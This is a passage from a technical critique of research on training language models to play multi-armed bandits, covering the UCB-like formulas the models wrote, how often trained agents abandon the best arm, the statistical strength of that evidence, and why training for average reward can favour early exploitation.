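This explanation is incomplete because the model is scored on its own histories, not on UCB's. If UCB would return to a neglected arm and the model doesn't, UCB would normally keep choosing that arm in the following rounds, since the arm's bonus keeps growing. A greedy model then scores 0 in each round until it pulls the arm. One missed return can lose the model more reward than it would earn by matching all of the exploratory pulls in a typical UCB episode. The reward therefore penalizes abandoning an arm, but only if UCB would return to it within the 50 rounds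 of a training episode.

### The formulas the models wrote

The reasoning that the trained models wrote suggests which rule they had settled on. In 98% of its replies, the Gaussian-trained 7B model gave this formula for the value of an arm:

$$Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log\left(N_t(a) + 1\right)}{N_t(a)}}$$

UCB has $\log t$ in the numerator of its bonus, but the model's version replaces this with a term that depends only on how many times that arm has been pulled. The 7B model trained on Bernoulli tasks learned a simpler bonus, $C/\sqrt{N_t(a)}$. Neither learned bonus changes while the agent pulls other arms.

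Suppose an agent has two arms and $C = 0.5$. One arm, the leader, has an average reward of 1.0. The other returned 0.0 on its only pull. The table compares UCB with the Gaussian model's formula while the agent keeps pulling the leader. The leader's value is the same under both formulas because the total number of pulls is always one more than the leader's own.

| Total pulls | Leader, both formulas | Other arm, UCB | Other arm, learned formula |
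|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.416 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| 10 | 1.253 | 0.759 | 0.416 |
| 50 | 1.141 | 0.989 | 0.416 |
| 125 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.416 |
| 300 | 1.069 | 1.194 | 0.416 |

UCB returns to the other arm at about round 125. Under the learned formula, that arm's value stays at 0.416 while the leader's never falls below 1.0, so the agent never returns to it. In the Gaussian training tasks, an arm with this record would still have about a 9% chance of being the better one.

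Both formulas pick the leader in all 50 rounds of a training episode and earn the same reward, so training on this bandit could not teach the model to prefer UCB's formula. In a 300-round episode, the learned formula would score 0 in every round from about round 125 on.

The formulas do choose different arms within 50 rounds when the arms' rewards are closer. If the other arm had returned 0.3, UCB would have gone back to it after about 24 pulls, but the learned formula never would have. The model would then have scored 0 for the rest of the training episode. Training therefore provided some evidence against the learned formula, which makes it more surprising that the model kept it.

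The harm from the formula depends on the constant. In the replies that Chen and colleagues print, the models use $C = 1$, not the teacher's 0.5. A Gaussian arm with one pull then gets a bonus of 0.833, which is still too small to bring the agent back in the table's example. Suppose the best arm has a mean of 1.0 and the leader's average has settled at its true mean of 0.8. The agent drops the best arm for good if that arm's first reward is below about −0.03, which happens 15% of the time. UCB with $C = 0.5$ would still ignore the arm after 300 rounds in about 9% of cases, but it would return to it later.

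A result in bandit theory covers bonuses of the form $C/\sqrt{N}$, which the Bernoulli model used. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) study customers who each choose between two products after seeing all the earlier reviews. Each customer values a product within $\sqrt{\eta/N}$ of its average rating, where $N$ is the number of ratings and $\eta$ is fixed. The Bernoulli model's bonus fits this pattern with $\eta = C^2$. They prove that, with probability at least $e^{-O(\eta)}$, the customers never choose the better product, however many customers there are, so regret grows linearly. To avoid this, $\eta$ has to grow with the logarithm of the horizon, as it does in standard UCB.

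Their main theorem assumes that every arm starts with many ratings, more than 250 if $\eta = 1$, and they deal with smaller starting samples separately. The theorem doesn't cover the Gaussian model's bonus, because its logarithm grows with the arm's own pulls. But this growth raises only the values of arms that the agent keeps pulling, which makes the agent less likely to return to a neglected arm.

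An algorithm with linear regret in theory can still fail rarely over a short run. With $C = 1$, the Bernoulli model's formula is the same shortcut that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used as their UCB baseline, which had suffix failures in only 2% of 100-round episodes. Bernoulli rewards can't be negative, so if the leading arm averages 0.4, an arm that has returned only zeros isn't permanently abandoned until its seventh zero. Gaussian rewards have no lower limit, so a single bad draw can be enough to make the algorithm abandon an arm permanently.

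### How closely the model follows its formula

Chen and colleagues checked the written formula against the model's choices. They define the match rate as the share of rounds in which the model picks the same arm that a given algorithm would pick from the same history. In the first 50 rounds on Gaussian tasks, the match rate with UCB stayed above 80% for both the model trained on agreement and the supervised model, and the supervised model was closer to UCB. This is weak evidence that the models learned to explore, because a greedy rule would also often match UCB.

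The learned formula predicted the choices of the model trained on agreement better than UCB did, which is some evidence that the model's reasoning reflects what it does. When the model departed from the formula, it chose the greedy arm more than 86% of the time. In those cases the formula favoured exploring another arm, so the model is greedier than the rule it writes down.

Some departures may come from arithmetic errors, which Chen and colleagues say were frequent. They print one reply that the final Gaussian model wrote after 68 pulls. The table compares the bonuses in that reply with the correct values for the formula it used, with $C = 1$.

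| Arm | Pulls | Average reward | Correct bonus | Written bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1.421 | 0.741 | 0.549 |
| 1 | 60 | 1.110 | 0.262 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 2 | −2.903 | 0.741 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.197 | 0.680 | 0.302 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.842 | 0.833 | 0.693 |

The model left out the square root in the bonuses for the arms with one or two pulls, and the other two bonuses are wrong in some other way. These errors don't affect the choice, because arm 1 leads by about two points with the written values, the correct ones or UCB's.

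All five errors make the bonus smaller, but that doesn't necessarily make the model greedier, because its choice depends only on the differences between arms. The leader's bonus shrank by 0.222. The bonuses of the arms with one or two pulls shrank by less, which slightly narrowed their gap to the leader, while the bonus of the arm with three pulls shrank by more, which widened its gap. One reply isn't enough to show whether errors like these explain the greedy departures.

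The reply printed for the agreement model trained on Bernoulli tasks is more accurate. The task has negative averages, which the model never saw in training, but it does every sum correctly (−0.879 + 1 = 0.121, for instance). The supervised model trained on Bernoulli tasks often failed at such sums. Chen and colleagues also found that this agreement model stayed robust on Gaussian tasks. Rewarding only the final choice may damage a model's arithmetic less than training it on thousands of worked calculations with positive numbers.

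### Why the correct formula disappeared

Early in training, the Gaussian model wrote the correct UCB formula, but it later stopped writing it. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that credit assignment failed. In their view, wrong calculations led to wrong choices, and training then penalized the formula instead of the arithmetic or the choice of constant.

The mechanism is plausible, because each reply gets a single score, and a miss lowers the probability of the formula along with that of the faulty sum. The update isn't simply a mistake, since a formula that leads this model to more misses does score lower at that stage. But the update can't reflect how much higher the same formula might have scored later, once the model's arithmetic had improved.

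There is little published evidence for this explanation. Chen and colleagues print only one early reply, the one with the wrong bonuses described in the first section. In it, the model picks the same arm as UCB with $C = 0.5$, so it earned the full reward. The learned formula also isn't obviously easier to calculate. UCB needs one logarithm per round, while the learned formula needs a different one for each number of pulls, though the logarithms of 2 and 3 come up often enough to memorize. Difficulty with arithmetic explains the Bernoulli model's formula better, because that formula has no logarithm.

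The constant may have mattered as much as the arithmetic. In the two-arm example, correct UCB with $C = 1$ would return to the other arm after 10 pulls, while the teacher would wait until about round 125. A model that calculated this perfectly would therefore be marked wrong for exploring, while a model using the learned formula with $C = 1$ would match the teacher in all 50 rounds. When the other arm has returned 0.3, correct UCB probably matches the teacher more often, because the learned formula keeps disagreeing with the teacher from about round 25 to the end of the episode.

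Chen and colleagues don't report which formula received more reward on average during training. Counting how often early replies matched the teacher, separately for each formula, would show whether the correct one was in fact penalized. Training against a teacher with $C = 1$ would show how much of the penalty came from the constant.

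## How often trained agents abandon the best arm

All four training methods improved the 7B model's average reward. Chen and colleagues also counted suffix failures, the episodes in which an agent permanently stops pulling the best arm. They concluded that trained agents are more prone than base models to "early catastrophic failure". Their counts support this conclusion only weakly for the 7B model, and mostly support the opposite for the 3B model.

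### The 7B agents

The table covers agents trained and tested on five-armed Gaussian tasks. Every episode lasted 300 rounds, so a failure from round 50 means the agent never pulled the best arm in the last 251 rounds. Each failure rate corresponds to a whole number of episodes out of 64.

| Agent | Average reward, 50 rounds | 300 rounds | Best-arm frequency, 300 rounds | Greedy frequency, 300 rounds | Failures from round 50 | Failures from round 150 |
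|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 16 (25.0%) | 16 (25.0%) |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 2 (3.1%) | 3 (4.7%) |
| Thompson Sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 78.5% | 85.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 7B before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 7B, raw reward | 0.81 | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 1 (1.6%) | 3 (4.7%) |
| 7B, regret-shaped | 0.84 | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 2 (3.1%) | 4 (6.2%) |
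| 7B, supervised | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 4 (6.2%) | 4 (6.2%) |
| 7B, expert agreement | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 5 (7.8%) | 6 (9.4%) |

After 50 rounds, Greedy and UCB both have a reward of 0.91, but Greedy has already abandoned the best arm for good in a quarter of its episodes. A study that stopped at the training horizon and reported only reward would have found no difference between the two algorithms.

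Even over 300 rounds, the difference in reward is modest. Between rounds 51 and 300, UCB earned about 9 more reward per episode than Greedy and pulled the best arm about 26 more times. Each extra pull of the best arm therefore added roughly 0.35 reward, although the published averages are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. The average gap between the two best arms in these tasks is 0.67, so Greedy seems to abandon the best arm mostly when another arm is nearly as good.

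The untrained 7B model never had a suffix failure, yet it earned about 66 fewer rewards per episode than Greedy. It avoided the failure by never settling on an arm. In rounds 51 to 300, it gave 31% of its pulls to arms that didn't have the highest average, compared with 11% for Thompson Sampling. If only average reward matters, any of the four trained models is a better choice than the untrained one on these tasks.

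Chen and colleagues write that the trained agents fail more often than both the base model and the theoretically optimal algorithms. The trained agents did fail more often than Thompson Sampling, but not consistently more often than UCB. From round 50, UCB and regret-shaped RL each had two failures and raw-reward RL had one. From round 150, raw-reward RL tied with UCB, and regret-shaped RL had one more failure than either.

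The failures also didn't all start early. In two of the raw-reward RL agent's three failed episodes, it last pulled the best arm between rounds 50 and 149. All four of the supervised model's failures had begun by round 50.

### Two groups of episodes

Chen and colleagues also plotted how often each agent pulled the best arm in each episode. For the base model, the distribution is roughly normal, with one peak. After training, it has two peaks, because the agent pulls the best arm either almost always or very rarely.

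Greedy's results show where this shape comes from. It chose the best arm 71.7% of the time over 300 rounds and dropped it in 25% of episodes. If the dropped episodes contributed almost nothing, the other 48 averaged about 96%, so hardly any episode can have been near the overall average of 72%.

A good agent should be in the upper hump after 300 rounds, so a second hump is not itself a fault. The base model has only one hump because it fails to reach the upper one. The problem is the lower hump, and counting suffix failures understates its size. An agent that returns to the best arm once after round 150, gets another poor reward and leaves again doesn't count as a suffix failure, though it loses nearly as much as one that never returned.

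UCB's figures show this happening. Even if its three failed episodes contributed nothing to its best-arm frequency, the other 61 averaged at most 85%. Exploratory pulls explain less than 5 percentage points of the shortfall, so at least 10% of the pulls in those 61 episodes went to an arm that had the highest average at the time but wasn't the best. UCB spent long stretches on the wrong arm in episodes that the measure counts as successes.

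The same arithmetic shows how the model trained on expert agreement could fail more often than UCB and still pull the best arm more often overall. It can have pulled the best arm at most 149 times in each of its six failed episodes, so it must have pulled it at least 89% of the time, on average, in the other 58. In those 58 episodes, it stayed on the best arm more than UCB did.

### How strong the evidence is

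Sixty-four episodes per agent are few for an event this rare, so five failures against none is not clear evidence that the agents fail at different rates. If both agents were equally likely to fail, the probability that all five failures would fall to the same agent is 0.058 (Fisher's exact test).

| Comparison | Failures from round 50 | p-value | Failures from round 150 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
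| Raw reward and base model | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 3 and 0 | 0.24 |
| Regret-shaped and base model | 2 and 0 | 0.50 | 4 and 0 | 0.12 |
| Supervised and base model | 4 and 0 | 0.12 | 4 and 0 | 0.12 |
| Expert agreement and base model | 5 and 0 | 0.06 | 6 and 0 | 0.03 |
| Expert agreement and UCB | 5 and 2 | 0.44 | 6 and 3 | 0.49 |

Only one of these comparisons is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. It would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four trained agents, which lowers the threshold to 1.25%.

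Fisher's test treats the two sets of episodes as independent, but Chen and colleagues used the same 64 random seeds for every agent, so the agents faced the same bandits, some of which are harder than others. McNemar's test suits this design better. It uses only the bandits on which exactly one of two agents failed, and checks whether those failures split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The base model never failed, so every failure of the trained model counts. The p-values are 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625 from round 50 and 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031 from round 150, close to those from Fisher's test.

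The paired comparison with UCB depends on how many bandits both agents failed on, which the published figures don't include. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if the model trained on expert agreement failed on every bandit that UCB failed on and on three more. Even then, the p-value would be 0.25, and any other overlap would make it larger. The 64 episodes are therefore not enough to establish that any of the trained 7B models abandons the best arm more often than UCB does.

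All four trained models lean in the same direction, with 17 failures from round 150 in 256 episodes. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because all four models played the same bandits, and a few on which the best arm starts with bad rewards could account for many of the failures. Counting how many different bandits caused the failures would show whether this is the case, and would require no new episodes.

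The base model's true failure rate is uncertain too, even though it had no failures in 64 episodes. An agent with a true failure rate of 4% would get through that many episodes without a failure about 7% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the base model extends to 5.6%. For the model trained on expert agreement, five failures in 64 episodes are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 17%.

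Each method produced only one model for each task and size, so more test episodes would not show how much the failure rate varies between training runs.

A trained 7B model probably abandons the best arm more often than the base model does, if only because the base model is so unlikely to commit to any arm. The change in the histograms also supports this. The data don't show how large the increase is, or whether it exceeds what UCB would produce at the same setting.

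### The 3B models

The smaller model gives a different picture.

| Agent | Average reward, 300 rounds | Best-arm frequency, 300 rounds | Greedy frequency, 50 rounds | 300 rounds | Failures from round 50 | Failures from round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 0.43 | 32.7% | 85.9% | 67.8% | 8 (12.5%) | 8 (12.5%) |
| 3B, raw reward | 0.69 | 49.1% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 4 (6.2%) | 5 (7.8%) |
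| 3B, regret-shaped | 0.75 | 56.9% | 77.7% | 71.5% | 0 | 1 (1.6%) |
| 3B, supervised | 1.04 | 80.8% | 83.5% | 93.9% | 4 (6.2%) | 6 (9.4%) |
| 3B, expert agreement | 0.95 | 71.2% | 81.7% | 89.0% | 9 (14.1%) | 11 (17.2%) |

Three of the four methods lowered the number of failures. Expert-agreement RL raised it, and from round 50 the increase was a single episode. The general claim that training makes agents more likely to fail early therefore doesn't hold for this model.

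The clearest change is also a reduction in failures. The base model failed from round 50 in eight episodes and the regret-shaped model in none (paired p = 0.008). From round 150, the counts are eight and one. The p-value is then 0.016 if the regret-shaped model's one failure was on a bandit where the base model also failed, and 0.039 if it was not. The statistical evidence for this reduction is stronger than for any of the increases in the 7B model.

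The regret-shaped 3B model rarely abandons an arm because, like the untrained 7B model, it rarely settles on one. More than a quarter of its pulls went to arms that didn't have the highest average. It pulled the best arm in only 57% of rounds and earned 0.75 per pull, less than the untrained 7B model, so its low rate of abandonment is not evidence that it explores well.

Over the first 50 rounds, the 3B base model picked the arm with the highest average 86% of the time, nearly as often as Greedy, but it pulled the truly best arm only 29% of the time, compared with 65% for Greedy. An agent that tried all five arms once and then followed the averages would do much better. The model probably left some arms untried, so it was comparing averages for only some of the five. Checking this would require its action coverage, which Chen and colleagues don't report.

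The 3B base model's greedy frequency fell to 64% after round 50, while the 7B base model's rose from 49% to 69%. The averages over the whole episode, 68% for the 3B model and 65% for the 7B model, don't show these changes.

Training brought both models to about the same level of early greediness. Over the first 50 rounds, the eight trained agents had greedy frequencies between 77.7% and 85.4%, close to UCB's 83.3%. The 7B model started far below this range and became greedier with training, while the 3B model started slightly above it and became less greedy.

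The Gemma 2 2B model of Schmied and colleagues fits the same pattern, since it tried few arms before training and more afterwards. In both studies, training seems to move a model towards a moderate amount of early exploration, whether it started with less or more.

Models that are about equally greedy can differ widely in how often they pull the best arm. In its first 50 pulls, the 3B model trained on raw rewards was greedy 81% of the time and pulled the best arm 32% of the time. The supervised 3B model was greedy 84% of the time and pulled the best arm 70% of the time. The two models either used their few non-greedy pulls very differently or spread them differently over the episode.

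Chen and colleagues also observe that the two 3B models trained on UCB's choices had higher failure rates than the two trained on the bandit's rewards. They take this as a sign that the gains came from more sophisticated greedy play. Most of the difference comes from the model trained with expert-agreement RL. The supervised model and the raw-reward model each had four failures from round 50. From round 150, the supervised model had six and the raw-reward model had five.

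Expert-agreement RL is also the only case where a trained model may really be worse than UCB. From round 150, the 3B model failed in 11 episodes and UCB in three. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.04, and the paired test gives one between 0.008 and 0.06, depending on how many episodes both failed in. The trained model still earned more than twice as much reward per pull as its base model, which failed almost as often. It is the clearest example of training that greatly raises average reward without reducing the risk of abandoning the best arm.

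### Where greedy play costs most

The best arm in the Gaussian training tasks usually stands out after a few pulls, so an agent can decide early with little risk. Chen and colleagues tested their agents on 15 kinds of task in all, and deciding early is much riskier in some of them.

The table compares five-armed Gaussian tasks by how hard it is to tell the two best arms apart. The fourth column gives how many times each of these two arms must be pulled before the random error in the difference between their averages is as small as the typical gap. The last column gives the chance that a single pull of the best arm returns a reward low enough to keep UCB with $C = 0.5$ on the second-best arm through round 300.

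| Task | Average gap between the two best arms | Standard deviation of the noise | Pulls of each arm needed | Chance that one bad pull shuts out the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task | 0.67 | 1.00 | 5 | 4% |
| Means and noise both scaled up by √3 | 1.16 | 1.73 | 5 | 9% |
| Means between 0 and 1, noise variance 1 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 72 | 10% |
| Means between 0 and 1, noise variance 3 | 0.17 | 1.73 | 216 | 23% |
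| Means between 0 and 1, noise variance 5 | 0.17 | 2.24 | 360 | 28% |

The rewards in the scaled-up task (second row) vary more, but their means are also further apart, so the best arm is no harder to find. The task mainly tests whether a model can handle larger numbers, so the trained 7B models' good results on it don't show that they are robust to noise.

All the trained models did poorly on the harder tasks in the last three rows. Chen and colleagues attribute this to greedy bias. Judging an arm on one or two pulls does little harm when five pulls are enough to rank the arms, but it is close to guessing when 72 are needed. Raw-reward RL's slight lead on these tasks fits this explanation, since it was the least greedy of the trained 7B models on the training task.

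However, greed can't account for all of the loss. With a noise variance of 3, separating the two best arms takes 432 pulls on those arms alone, but the test ends after 300, so no algorithm could reliably find the best arm. A useful comparison would measure both failure counts and regret for the models and for an algorithm that explores more on the same bandits. The published failure counts cover only the tasks that the models were trained on.

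The last column also suggests that part of the weakness comes from the teacher, UCB. A value of $C$ that suits a noise variance of 1 is too small for a variance of 5, and a model that copied UCB perfectly would have the same problem. Retuning $C$ for each task, or using a version of UCB that estimates the noise from the rewards, would show how much of the weakness comes from the student.

Greedy play goes wrong more often on the noisy tasks, but each mistake loses less reward. Staying with the second-best arm loses about 0.17 per pull, or 50 over an episode, compared with 0.67 per pull and 200 per episode on the training task. A task with one outstanding arm and very noisy rewards would make mistakes both frequent and large, but none of the 15 tasks is quite like that.

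With ten arms, the untrained 7B model's best-arm frequency stopped rising early, and Chen and colleagues infer that the model had committed to an inferior arm. If so, the model avoided suffix failures only with five arms. The flat average doesn't prove that the model committed to an inferior arm, because the curve would look the same if it kept spreading its pulls over several good arms. Counting suffix failures with ten arms would distinguish the two explanations.

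### How to test for abandonment

An evaluation meant to detect this problem needs more episodes than usual, among other changes. UCB abandoned the best arm in roughly 3% of episodes, and the 7B model trained on expert agreement did so in roughly 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 3% and 8% at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 320 episodes per agent. With 64 episodes per agent, the chance is below one in four.

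Running 320 episodes of 300 rounds each requires 96,000 model replies per agent and task, five times as many as Chen and colleagues used. Testing the base model and the four trained ones on one task would take 480,000 replies. A single reinforcement learning run generated 1.6 million replies during training, so 96,000 is only 6% of that number.

Shared seeds can reduce the number of episodes needed to compare two agents. If the worse agent fails on all the bandits that the better one fails on, plus some others, a paired test needs only about 160 episodes. If the failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number. Researchers can tighten the pairing by drawing a list of rewards for each arm in advance, so that the third pull of arm 2, for example, gives every agent the same reward. The comparison then depends less on chance, because the agents share the same random variation in rewards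 as well as the same means.

Counting only failures takes even less compute. A test episode can stop as soon as the agent pulls the best arm in round 50 or later, because that pull rules out a suffix failure from round 50. Most episodes of a trained agent would end soon after round 50, and the rest would continue until the agent pulled the best arm or reached round 300. But the shortened episodes would give no regret figures for the later rounds.

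The choice of summary statistic for regret matters as much as the number of episodes. For example, one agent might have a regret of 30 in every 300-round episode, while another has a regret of 15 in 92% of episodes and 200 in the other 8%. A regret of 200 is about what an agent would accumulate by staying with the second-best arm of a typical training task. The two agents have almost the same mean regret, but the second agent's median is half the first's.

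| Agent | Mean regret | Median regret | Average regret of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Sometimes stuck | 30 | 15 | 163 |

The two agents have the same mean, but the one that gets stuck has the better median. Its risk shows up only in the average over the worst episodes, known in finance as expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. Chen and colleagues rightly show whole distributions of regret instead of a single mean, but they focus on typical performance, and many of their box plots leave out the outliers. With five or six failures in 64 episodes, most of the episodes in which the agent abandons the best arm would be among those outliers.

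A worst-tail average partly reflects how hard the bandits are, because some produce high regret for every agent. Subtracting Thompson Sampling's regret on the same bandit, averaged over many simulated runs, removes much of the effect of difficulty. The tail then contains the episodes in which the agent did badly compared with what was possible, rather than just the hardest bandits. The worst 10% of 64 episodes is only six episodes, which is another reason to run several hundred.

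The tasks should include some that penalize early decisions. A reasonable set would keep the training task as a reference and add tasks with close means and more noise, tasks with more arms, and tasks with a shifted reward centre. The shifted tasks need separate treatment because a model that miscalculates with negative numbers can drop the best arm for reasons unrelated to exploration. Checking the sums in the model's written reasoning can separate these errors from poor exploration. Each task should also include a comparison with a version of UCB tuned to its noise.

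The 7B base model and Greedy fail in opposite ways, so the test should combine suffix failures with best-arm frequency per episode and K × MinFrac near the end of the horizon. Each method also needs several training runs, such as the three that Schmied and colleagues averaged over, for the results to describe the method rather than one particular model.

The horizon should extend well beyond the training episodes. Six times as long is a good start, but even 300 rounds are not always enough to distinguish UCB from the formula that the expert-agreement model wrote. Simply playing more rounds takes a lot of compute, since 320 episodes of 3,000 rounds would require almost a million replies.

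A summarized history contains everything the model knows about the past, so a researcher can test whether it returns to an abandoned arm without running a long episode. The researcher can take a history in which one arm has a single bad reward, raise the leader's count from 50 to 500 and then to 5,000 while keeping its average the same, and ask for the next pull each time. In the two-arm example from the previous section, UCB would switch once the total reached about 125 pulls, whereas the learned formula would never switch. Each count requires only a handful of replies. This test could mislead on its own, because prompts that looked normal in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' single-decision experiments failed over whole episodes. Counts in the thousands are also far outside the training data, so a model might return to the arm, or fail to, because it miscalculated a logarithm.

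## Why training for the average favours early exploitation

For an agent that maximizes average reward, an exploratory pull is worth making only if it adds more reward later than it loses now. That depends on how many rounds remain, how much weight later rewards get, and how often the pull leads to a better arm. If any of these is small enough, the policy with the highest average reward stops trying arms that sometimes turn out to be the best.

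### A trial that doesn't pay

Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. A second, untried arm gives 1 on every pull in 4% of episodes and 0 on every pull in the rest, so a single pull reveals which kind it is. Trying it gives an expected reward of 0.04 instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.46. If the new arm is good, the agent gets 0.5 more in every later round. Averaged over all episodes, that is a gain of 0.02 per later round (0.04 × 0.5), so trying the arm raises the average total reward only if more than 23 rounds remain afterward.

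| Rounds in the episode | Average total reward, never trying | Average total reward, trying first | Loss from never trying when the new arm is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 9.92 | 10 |
| 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 50 | 25 | 25.52 | 25 |
| 300 | 150 | 155.52 | 150 |

Over 50 rounds, trying the new arm raises the average reward by only 2%. But in the 4% of episodes where the new arm is good, an agent that never tries it earns only half the reward it could have.

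Discounting affects whether the trial is worthwhile. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the gain from the trial adds up to at most 0.02 × γ/(1 − γ), even in an episode that never ends. At γ = 0.95, the discount that Chen and colleagues used between rounds, this limit is 0.38. The trial itself still loses 0.46, so it is never worthwhile. At γ = 0.96, the limit rises to 0.48, and the trial is worthwhile if at least 78 rounds remain.

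### Separating the causes

Five features of training could push a model towards early exploitation. They don't all apply to every training method, and the evidence for them varies.

| Possible cause | Methods it can affect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short training horizon | All four | Isolated in small recurrent networks, inferred for language models |
| Discounting | Raw-reward and regret-shaped RL | Varied in one language model, without a measure of abandoned arms |
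| Averaging over tasks | Raw-reward and regret-shaped RL directly, the other two through the choice of teacher | Inferred from the objective |
| Rare exploratory pulls | All four | Inferred from the training data and the way training proceeds |
| Keeping the version with the lowest regret | All four | Inferred |

Discounting can't be the whole explanation. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor expert-agreement RL depends on rewards from later rounds, yet among the 7B models, those trained with these two methods had the most suffix failures from round 50.

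Some models also commit early without any bandit training. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) let language model agents delegate work for 50 rounds to either of two peers, A and B, of which A was better. Over 30 runs, the agents usually chose A either almost every time or almost never, because they settled on one peer within the first few rounds. The UCB algorithm mostly settled on A. Training on rewards may therefore preserve or strengthen an existing tendency to commit early.

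### The training horizon

The clearest experiment on horizon length comes from Lange and Sprekeler's *Learning Not to Learn* (2020), which trained recurrent networks on a two-armed bandit. One arm always pays 0. The other pays noisy rewards around a mean that changes from episode to episode and averages −1, so it is usually the worse choice. They varied the spread of these means, the noise and the episode length, and compared the networks with the best policy, which they could calculate.

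The calculation assumes that the agent tests the uncertain arm a fixed number of times and then chooses one arm for the rest of the episode. If the means and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the uncertain arm is better in 16% of episodes. One test pull lowers that round's reward by 1 on average and raises the reward in each later round by about 0.025, so it increases the total only if at least 40 rounds follow. In shorter episodes, the best policy never pulls the uncertain arm.

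The trained networks behaved much as the calculation predicts. They explored in some tasks and always took the safe arm in others, even in episodes where the uncertain arm was better. They explored in a wider range of tasks when episodes were longer.

Chance also mattered near the boundary between the two kinds of task. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights on a task where exploring was slightly better. Some learned to explore, while others gave up exploring altogether. Chen and colleagues trained only one model per method, so their results can't show whether another run of the same method would have learned the opposite behaviour near such a boundary.

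The networks also adapted poorly to new episode lengths. In a maze with three kinds of goal, networks trained on short episodes kept walking to a goal with a small reward and a fixed location, while those trained on longer episodes searched for larger rewards in uncertain places. The networks earned less reward per round the further the test length was from the training length.

No comparable experiment isolates the effect of the horizon in a language model trained on bandits. Chen and colleagues used one episode length throughout training, and a model has no reason to explore more in a longer test if its prompt omits the horizon. Training copies of one model on episodes of 25, 50 and 200 rounds would test the effect directly, but only if the discount factor were high enough for rewards in the extra rounds to influence training.

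### Discounting

*Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that a discount factor of γ gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) rounds. At 0.95 this is 20 rounds, less than half the length of the training episodes. Chen and colleagues also add an estimate of the reward after round 50, but those later rounds carry only 8% of the total weight. Longer training episodes at the same discount would therefore barely change which policy scores best.

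Early in training, the effective horizon may be even shorter. Until the critic has learned that a more informative history is worth more, credit for an exploratory pull shrinks each round by the factor of 0.9025 in the advantage formula given earlier. The gain of 0.02 per round then adds up to only about 0.19, less than the 0.46 lost by exploring.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* did vary the discount factor in a language model. It fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to estimate the value of each arm on three-armed Bernoulli bandits that lasted 30 tries on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent scored 0.70 and Thompson Sampling scored 0.61, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is always choosing the best arm. Setting the factor to 0, so that only the immediate reward counted, made no appreciable difference. The agent's choices still varied at first and became more consistent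 as it gained experience.

The paper suggests that the model's estimates vary with the context as if it were sampling them from a distribution, which would make its choices resemble Thompson Sampling. The results don't establish this. The paper has no Greedy baseline, and over short runs Greedy can earn as much as algorithms that explore. Greedy with random tie-breaking would also start with varied choices and become more consistent. The training data came from random play, so the agent learned from pulls of every arm, whether or not it would have chosen them. Measuring suffix failures over longer episodes would be a better test.

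The discount did matter in the same paper's grid world, where reaching a goal takes several steps. Raising it from 0 to 0.9 increased the score from 0.41 to 0.67.

Related evidence comes from tasks that allow several attempts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on games and online shopping. Standard reinforcement learning does not reward an attempt for information that helps the agent on the next one. With one standard method, the model solved 48.8% of Minesweeper boards on the first attempt and only 51.6% within three.

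Jiang and colleagues then trained models over sequences of three attempts and discounted rewards from later attempts by a factor of 0.6. This improved success rates by 11 to 19 percentage points on three tasks, but their method also makes the model write a reflection after each attempt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discount.

### Averaging, rare exploration and checkpoint choice

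Averaging over tasks doesn't always discourage exploration. In the worked example, with 50 undiscounted rounds, trying the new arm gives the higher average reward. But a rare loss has little effect on the average, so a somewhat shorter horizon or a lower discount factor can make ignoring the arm the better policy. None of the language model studies described so far compared a model trained on average reward with one trained on the worst episodes, with everything else equal, so the size of this effect is unknown.

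Chen and colleagues attribute greedy play mainly to an imbalance in the training data, in which frequent exploitation outweighs the few exploratory pulls. They didn't test this by changing the balance. Their supervised 7B model is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because it learned from data with the same imbalance yet made almost as many non-greedy pulls as UCB. Rare examples seem to be enough when each comes with the correct answer written out, but may not be when the model has to learn their value from a score.

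*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) describes how an agent can fail to learn to explore. Early in training, the agent hasn't yet learned to use what it finds, so exploring lowers its total reward on average. Training therefore makes exploration rarer before the agent learns to benefit from it. The paper reports that leading meta-learning methods can remain stuck this way however long they train, even on bandits.

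In the worked example, trying the new arm is worthwhile only if an agent that finds it to be good then pulls it in at least 47% of the remaining 49 rounds. Below that threshold, training would discourage the trial even though a better-trained agent would gain from it. The untrained 7B model picked the arm with the highest average in only 49% of its first 50 pulls on Gaussian tasks, so it may have started training without making full use of what it had found. Those tasks have their own threshold, which nobody has measured.

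Choosing which saved version to keep could add to the bias. Chen and colleagues kept the version with the lowest regret, without considering how often each version abandoned the best arm.

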